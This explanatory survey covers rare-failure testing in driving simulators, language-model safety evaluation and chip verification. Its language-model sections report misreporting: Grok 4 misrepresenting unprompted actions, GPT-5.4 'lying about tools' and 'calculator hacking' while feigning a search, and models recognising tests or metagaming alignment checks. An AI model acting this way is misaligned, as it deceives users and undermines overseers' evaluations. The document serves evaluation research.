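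Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call this error *false confidence*. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, where the car fails in the simulator but would pass on the road. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both the accuracy of the sensor data and the behaviour of the car. Even those 61 don't establish which differences between the simulator and the road change whether the car passes.

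### The same test in a simulator and on a track

The most direct check is to run matched tests in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving system Apollo. They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a right turn in which a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A run counted as unsafe if the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, measured centre to centre. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe.

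The team then repeated seven of the tests on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. Two had failed in the simulator and five had passed.

| Result in the simulator | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 8 | 5, including one collision | 62.5% |
| Passed | 15 | 1 | 93.3% |

The simulator was useful for choosing track tests. Setup took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day, so random testing would have been slow to find a failure that occurs in 2% of cases.

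These results are much weaker evidence that a simulated pass is safe. If the same proportions held for all 1,294 tests, about 16 of the simulated failures would be real, but about 85 of the simulated passes would be unsafe on the track. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the team deliberately included three passing tests that were close to failing ones. The other two passing tests had no unsafe runs, but they were run only five times in total, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

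A wide margin in the simulator didn't guarantee a wide margin on the track. Among the tests that passed in simulation, the one unsafe track run came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The simulated distance for that test was 5.85 metres, the second largest of the seven tests. Repeated track runs of the same test also differed, and in one test the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

Some of this variation came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore put the timing recorded on the track into the simulator and simulated each of four drives five more times. The largest deviations between the simulated and real paths were still about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while the simulated paths differed from each other by about 1 to 4. The team concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to give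 guarantees about the real car.

### Which errors change the verdict

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated errors in the simulated sensors from errors in the car's simulated movement. They used a small robot car on indoor tracks with obstacles. One driving system was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other used lidar and a conventional planner. They ran each system in a simulator, in the real car with simulated sensor data, in the real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data (*mixed reality*), and in the real car with real obstacles. The table gives the number of failed runs.

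| System and course | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator predicted camera-system failures on the difficult course that did not happen in reality, and it missed real failures in the unfamiliar room. On an easier course, both systems passed every run in all four setups, so testing only easy cases would have shown perfect agreement between simulation and reality.

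The simulated movement had large errors too. With the same throttle, the simulated car went 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Using the real car with simulated sensors removed nearly all of these errors, but the camera system still failed every run on the difficult course. When the team gave the lidar system's planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car passed all eight runs, so its earlier failures had come from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulator made too easy.

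Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in every row, but each row covered at most eight runs of a small car indoors. It may also work less well for floods, because engineers would have to add virtual water to the real sensor data, and the realism of that water is what they need to check.

More realistic images can make a simulated test's result more accurate. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system failed every run of a scenario rendered with ordinary computer graphics. When the researchers rebuilt the scene from camera recordings, the system completed every run and followed a path closer to the one it took in reality. The results are preliminary, and the method needs a recording of the place.

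### Agreement on ordinary cases

A high overall rate of agreement can hide disagreement about failures. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one on automatically generated scenarios. Their pass-or-fail results matched on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. But nearly all of the matches were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, fewer than one in ten failed in both. In most disagreements, the simple simulator missed a failure that the detailed one found.

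A simulator can also be useful without matching reality exactly, if its errors are consistent. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests, such as stops and intersections, replayed two seconds of each recording and simulated the next eight. Measures such as how well the car stayed in the centre of its lane correlated strongly with the real values. Engineers can use this correlation to get a more precise estimate from the same amount of real driving:

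estimate = real average − β × (simulated average for the same events − simulated average for many more events).

The bracket shows whether the real events were unusually easy or hard, and β sets the size of the correction. With the best β and unlimited simulation, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation. If ρ is 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about five times as many real events alone. However, engineers need real events to measure ρ, and a strong correlation for lane-keeping doesn't imply a strong one for crashes.

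### Putting driving software into fatal crashes

Crash records contain real examples of how rare events begin. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) used fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo operated. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports and other records. The researchers, who worked at Waymo, then replaced one driver at a time with the company's software in simulation. They adjusted the timing so that the software would meet the same danger even if it drove more slowly than the person it replaced.

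Scanlon and colleagues ran 91 such simulations, based on 72 crashes. In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 collisions. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those collisions and made four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

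The 52 successes are less impressive than they look because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, and software that obeys signals and stays in its lane won't repeat those mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the crashes don't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

The 39 responses are a better test, but they depend on details that police reports often lack. The team used one reconstruction of each crash, assumed average sensor performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic. In 12 of the 32 avoided collisions, the software had to brake hard or swerve, so a small error in the reconstruction could have changed the outcome. Repeating each simulation five times made almost no difference, but all five runs used the same reconstruction. The team also assumed that the other driver never braked or swerved to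 avoid the collision, which probably made the test harder.

No recording can confirm these simulated outcomes, since a person was driving in the original crash. Comparing two drivers within the simulator is somewhat more reliable, because some errors affect both equally. Waymo later used the avoidable responder crashes to compare its software with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver.

### Scoring simulated traffic against recordings

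Engineers who replay recorded traffic around a car have a problem as soon as the car does something new. The recorded vehicles can't react, so they may drive straight into it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, note that replay therefore makes other drivers seem too aggressive, while simple rule-based drivers are too accommodating. Their benchmark tests models that learn to generate traffic:

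1. The model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement.
2. It generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every road user in the scene.
3. For each measure, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or whether a collision occurs, a program counts how often each range of values appears in the 32 versions.
4. The program calculates how probable the recorded values are under those frequencies. If a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in the same range as the recorded speed, the probability is 0.25.
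5. It combines the measures into a weighted average.

On Waymo's benchmark in 2023, the best model scored 0.645, and a simulation in which vehicles kept their speed and direction scored 0.287. Thirty-two copies of the real future scored only 0.722, because the benchmark compares each moment with the spread of values over the whole eight seconds. Waymo has since changed the measures, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

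The benchmark is a weak test of rare events because its final score is an average over all recordings, each scored between 0 and 1. If one recording in 10,000 contains a certain danger, a model that never generates it loses at most 0.0001. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain few extreme events. They also found that some entrants had removed simulated collisions, which can make the car under test look safer than it is.

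Errors in the recordings also affect the score. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found apparent collisions in 4.2% of the trajectories from 5,000 recordings and departures from the road in 16.3%, and attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. Collisions and road departures together make up half of the score. A copy of the recorded driving with all these events removed scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. A traffic simulator should contain real collisions at their true rate, but it shouldn't gain points for reproducing labelling errors.

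In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often than models that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, so developers should be careful about training directly on the score. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) rewards each simulated version in a group according to how much the group's score would fall without it. This method produced record scores, but it also rewards a model for matching any errors in the benchmark.

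### Simulators that learn from video

A *generative world model* is a neural network that learns from video how scenes look and change, so programmers don't have to build each scene and write its physics. It predicts the next images from the previous ones and an action, such as steering left. Repeating the prediction produces a scene in which a car can drive.

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. It generates camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it through driving actions, for example to see what would have happened if the car had not yielded. They can also change the scene's layout, including roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describe the weather, time of day or an entire scene in words.

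Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving data learn from limited experience. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can show events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Further training lets it use what it learned from video to generate lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

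The argument is sound for how floods look, because the videos add information from outside the fleet's records. But ordinary flood videos contain no lidar data. If Waymo has few lidar recordings of deep water, the model has to infer a flood's lidar signals mostly from other scenes. Waymo's announcement gives no accuracy figures. It came two months before one of the company's cars drove onto a flooded road, so the ability to generate floods was evidently not enough to prevent that failure.

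Experiments on earlier video generators found that realistic-looking videos can get the physics wrong. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues gave several models the beginning of filmed physical experiments and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. The continuations followed physics poorly, and how well a model did was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple simulated collisions. The models predicted motion well within the range of their training examples, but outside it they tended to imitate the nearest example. Newer models may do better, but this fault would matter most for rare events.

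Other road users' reactions are also hard to generate. In the 2023 traffic benchmark, the best model scored nearly as well as the copied recordings on how sharply vehicles changed their turning speed (0.481 against 0.489), but clearly worse on the distance between road users (0.383 against 0.485). Ahmadi and colleagues explain that models trained only to imitate recordings make small errors that build up until the vehicles are in situations absent from the training data. The benchmarked models generate only movement, while a world model has to generate believable reactions as well as images.

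### Events that nobody has recorded

If nobody has recorded an event, engineers have nothing to compare the simulation with, but they can sometimes stage the event and record it. For example, a company can flood a section of test track and drive a car towards it. However, a shallow pool on a track lacks the traffic and darkness of a flooded underpass, and some events, such as tornadoes, can't be staged.

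Engineers can also check the parts of a simulation separately. For a flood, they could measure how lidar responds to a tank of water, how well wet brakes work and how strongly water pushes against a car. These tests would catch the lidar error in the example at the start of this section. They could miss effects that appear only when the parts interact, such as spray that covers the camera when the car drives through water.

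Near misses are another source of evidence, because they are much more common than crashes. If a simulator reproduces how often vehicles pass within three metres, two metres and one metre of each other, its estimate of how often they collide becomes more credible. The comparison assumes that crashes and near misses have the same causes. A driver who notices a danger late and swerves may produce a near miss, while one who never looks up may crash without swerving. A simulator could reproduce the late swerves perfectly but include no drivers who never look up.

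Experts can reject scenes that are clearly impossible, such as deep standing water on a steep slope. But Ahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ranking one traffic simulation can take a person more than 40 seconds. At 40 seconds each, a million simulations would take about 11,000 hours. And even if a scene seems plausible to an expert, a car's sensors and software might not respond to it as they would to the real event.

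### How regulators judge a simulator

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a car whose software drives it into water. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to test known hazards and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation can help with both tasks, but developers still have to justify trusting it.

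New UN rules for driverless systems also require evidence beyond simulation. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and tests on real roads as required evidence.

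A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how to assess whether a simulation is credible. Earlier UN testing guidelines set out five questions for this purpose:

- What can the simulation do, and what are the risks of using it?
- How closely does it reproduce the data it is meant to match?
- Are its data and algorithms sound?
- What training and experience do its users need?
- Is it suitable for the system and conditions under test?

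For rare events, the hardest question to answer is whether the simulation matches real data. A manufacturer might show that its simulator reproduces braking on wet roads but have no data on floods, so approval for one use shouldn't automatically carry over to the other. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), likewise said the UN rules are a beginning that will need refinement and should not be taken as definitive validation of the technology.

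The UN framework also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after release and report on safety. When a car fails on the road, engineers can recreate the event in the simulator with the same software version. If the simulated car stops where the real one drove on, the simulator needs correcting too, and earlier test passes in similar scenes may be wrong.

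## Experiments on rare behaviour in language models

Engineers can test a language model without simulating it, by giving the real model any text and reading the reply. The sim-to-real gap is therefore in the prompts, which may not resemble what users will write. The scale is also larger than in driving. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million. A test of 3,000 replies has a 0.3% chance of including one, but a product that sends 100 million replies a day will send about a hundred harmful ones.

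A language model normally picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies, and testing only one can miss rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference in safety that single replies did not reveal.

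These figures depend heavily on the judge, another model that labels each reply as harmful or harmless. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of the requests at least one reply labelled "harmful". The figure for Olmo-3-7B was 18%, which suggests that the judge wrongly flags harmless replies less often than that, at least for Olmo.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

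*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. It starts from a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific reply, this probability can be calculated without sampling by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to successive pieces of the text. A prompt that has never produced a bad reply can therefore still have a measurable risk, such as one in ten million.

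The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, their distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

where *p* is the elicitation probability. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ then falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. It follows that the worst prompt in *n* has a probability given by

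−ln *p* = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants from the fit.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, and the forecast assumes that it keeps halving.

| Number of prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
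| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | forecast |

Sampling one reply to each of the thousand test prompts would almost certainly produce no bad replies, but doing the same for a million prompts would produce five or six if the line holds. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the worst prompt in a thousand had measured 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90.

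Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using model-written prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

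Those tests mostly tracked one exact sentence per substance. In a smaller experiment, which counted any reply containing a key term, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model acting as an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had yet raised that probability above one half.

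The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows mathematically that the method tends to predict too many failures, which is the safer mistake, but can predict too few when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures. If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one. In the other 99% of tests, the ten highest scores all come from milder prompts.

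### Searching for inputs or modelling activations

Finding an input that makes a model fail can be harder than estimating how common such inputs are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes a secure hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that estimate probabilities because they could reveal dangers that a search for failing inputs would miss.

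Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of one) was a particular rare token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to get the true rates and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to see most of these tokens even once.

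Two of the methods used importance sampling, with inputs changed to make the target token more likely. A third, *quadratic logit decomposition*, split the final activations (numbers the model computes internally) from each run into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns *n* runs into *n*² artificial cases, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The method is accurate if the two parts are independent. If they tend to be extreme together, or never are, the recombined cases have the wrong frequencies.

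Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A fourth method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens, although an engineer wouldn't know those rates in practice.

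In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same test without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. Their method, which applies a variant of subset simulation to the activations, was less biased, although its errors varied more from token to token. It scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, quadratic logit decomposition scored best because it tended to overestimate. A team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a catastrophe might choose it for that reason.

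### Making a model fail more often

A harmful answer several paragraphs long is a much harder target than a single token. To study whole replies, Angell and colleagues added a fixed pattern to each model's activations, creating an unsafe version that gave harmful replies more often. Importance sampling from the unsafe version matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate of one in 10,000.

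Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Rewording sometimes changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk from about one in 8 million to 28%. The rate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a topic. The smallest estimates are also uncertain, because they were checked against 10,000 directly sampled replies per request, too few to confirm a rate of one in 8 million.

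Developers who have trained a failure out of a model have another way to amplify it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts with the original model and two thousand with the retrained one typically produced no failures, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped. Measuring the failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

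ALE compares the two models' probabilities for each next token and reverses the change that training made. If *M* is the original model and *N* the retrained one, the amplified model uses

log *p*_α = log *p*_M + α(log *p*_M − log *p*_N) + a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the retrained model, 0 gives the original, and higher values make the old failure more common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The program uses the token probabilities in those 124 failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with α, and extends a straight line in the logarithm of the rate back to 0 and −1.

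In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 with roughly a thousand labelled attempts. Reichherzer and colleagues also tried weighting the amplified failures, as in importance sampling. Weighting was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer pieces of code, the amplified model didn't always reproduce every kind of failure, so the weighted estimates were sometimes very inaccurate. The self-driving estimate that left out the lorries was wrong for the same reason.

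These methods need access to the model's internal numbers or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs only prompts and replies. It used subset simulation to look for extremely long replies, which waste computing power, and estimated how common they were with as few as 200 queries. It worked on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. But the program builds its prompts by picking tokens according to their position in another model's internal map of words, rather than drawing prompts from what people write. The estimates varied widely depending on which other model it used. Eshra and colleagues present the rates as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

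### Test situations that another model writes

Some failures appear only in a longer situation, such as a model that finds evidence of fraud while sorting a company's email. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to generate situations like this automatically. A test runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short description of what to test.
2. An *auditor* model fills in the details, plays the user and invents tools for the target model, along with their results.
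3. The target responds. The auditor adapts to its actions and can roll the conversation back to try something else.
4. A *judge* model reads the transcript and scores it for deception, cooperation with harmful requests and other behaviour.

With *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a researcher starts by naming a behaviour instead of a situation, and Bloom generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Its scores correlated strongly with human labels and separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The first release included results for four behaviours on 16 models.

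Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. New subjects included collusion between several models and private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. Two auditor models each ran every seed once with each target, producing 362 conversations per target, all scored by three judges. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misrepresenting what it had done.

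The scores are useful for comparing models but don't give failure rates. A model's average depends on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. The list of seeds, like a list of coverage bins, contains only what somebody thought to include.

Within a seed, the variety comes from the auditor, which tends to repeat certain behaviours. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found auditors repeatedly doing things that would not happen in real use. Vague seeds made this worse, because the auditor had more details to invent. The researchers rewrote the seeds with specific and varied names and places, removed wording that implied nobody was watching, and made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Running each seed with two auditors adds some variety, but *Petri 2.0* doesn't measure how much the conversations differ,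 so the 362 conversations could contain far fewer distinct tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Unrealistic details can also reveal that a situation is a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI measured this with GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or a test. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote during those conversations for remarks about being tested and for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will check or grade the answer.

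| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with the last reply regenerated | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden goals and deception | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29% |

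The separate copy relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues found that remarks about testing affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in regenerated conversations.

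Petri provides some evidence on how much test awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. Together with the improved seeds, this reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, while most of the ten models tested misbehaved about as often as before. Awareness may therefore have had little effect on those scores. But about half of the signs remained, and some models missed the temptations once they were less obvious, which could hide an increase in misbehaviour. Missing them probably explains why several models took less unprompted action in the more realistic tests. A realistic scene can be a weaker test because the rare opportunity is buried in ordinary material, as it would be in real use.

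### Regenerating real conversations

OpenAI's researchers instead test a new model on users' past conversations with an earlier one. They remove personal information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. After release, the researchers repeat the counts on real conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

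They compared this with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Between successive releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The regenerated conversations predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The difficult prompts oversample failures and have no weights to correct for it.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 rates. The table shows six of them, as cases per 100,000 replies.

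| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because that rate tripled between models. On average, though, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer for 8. The test was also not a pure forecast, because the researchers improved their method after the release but before they looked at the results, and corrected two errors in the comparison afterwards.

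The same grading model counted cases before and after release, so a consistent grading error would hardly affect the accuracy of the forecasts, but it could make the measured rates wrong. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary reply in 20,000, it would add 5 cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for extremism.

Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%.

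### What the forecasts missed after release

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often in real use as predicted. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the real product. The rate was still wrong when the researchers used GPT-5.4 to regenerate its own conversations, even though the users' messages then matched those in real use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setup, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

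Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. They later ran their search on regenerated conversations and found that it would have exposed the problem before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The forecasts don't cover incidents in which an AI agent damages files or breaks into a system, because the study left out OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its business customers. Agents are harder to test this way because a task may involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. A separate experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff therefore used another model to simulate the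 result of each action. At first, a model asked to tell real from simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulator also had a copy of the code as it was at the time of the task, past results and read-only access to network services. Plausible results on ordinary tasks don't show that the simulator would respond correctly to a rare, destructive action.

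Regenerated conversations are observational data, which makes them realistic but also means they contain few rare events. With roughly 700,000 conversations, the GPT-5.4 study could be expected to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred at least about three times in 100,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it with weights. Even that wouldn't help if the old conversations contain no requests that bring out the new failure, which may be the case when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

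## What surveys of chip projects show

Surveys cover hundreds of ordinary chip projects, but in much less detail than controlled experiments, which test a method on a few designs. Wilson Research Group runs the best-known survey of chip testing every two years for Siemens EDA, which sells chip-testing software. Harry Foster, the chief verification scientist at Siemens, writes up the results.

The survey's most quoted figure is *first-silicon success*, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. If the first version isn't good enough, the team has to correct the design and pay for another, called a *respin*. For the most advanced chips, a set of the masks that print the circuits costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

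Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, programmable chips whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture. In a September 2026 Siemens post, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster reports that 5% of the custom-chip participants had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. That 5% is about 16 people, with a sampling error of roughly 2.4 percentage points either way. Even if only 150 people answered the question in 2024, chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large.

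The earlier figures below come from Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) and other reports on the 2016 study, Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study*, Siemens' *Part 12* on the 2022 study, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* on the 2024 study.

| Study | First-silicon success | Custom-chip projects behind schedule | How Siemens now says it recruited participants |
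|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% | 69% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | Most | Sample provider |

### How many teams use these methods

Use of constrained-random simulation rose from 41% of projects in 2007 to 69% in 2010, and use of functional coverage rose from 40% to 69%, according to Siemens' *Part 9*, a post on the 2010 study. Foster later withdrew the 2010 adoption figures in *Trends in Functional Verification* because one list of engineers on unusually advanced projects had dominated the responses. Most of the rise was probably real, though, because Siemens' *Part 10* reports functional coverage at 66% in the 2012 study, which did not have this problem.

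Adoption then stopped growing. According to SemiWiki's summary of the 2016 results, well over half of projects used functional coverage and slightly fewer used constrained-random simulation. Use of constrained-random simulation seemed to have declined since 2014. Siemens' *Part 9* (2016) attributes this to an influx of participants working on chips with fewer than 100,000 gates (basic logic elements), because teams on very small chips seldom use advanced methods. Siemens' *Part 9* on the 2022 study describes adoption as flat for the past few studies. The 2026 summaries give no percentage for either method, but nothing in them suggests that teams have abandoned these methods.

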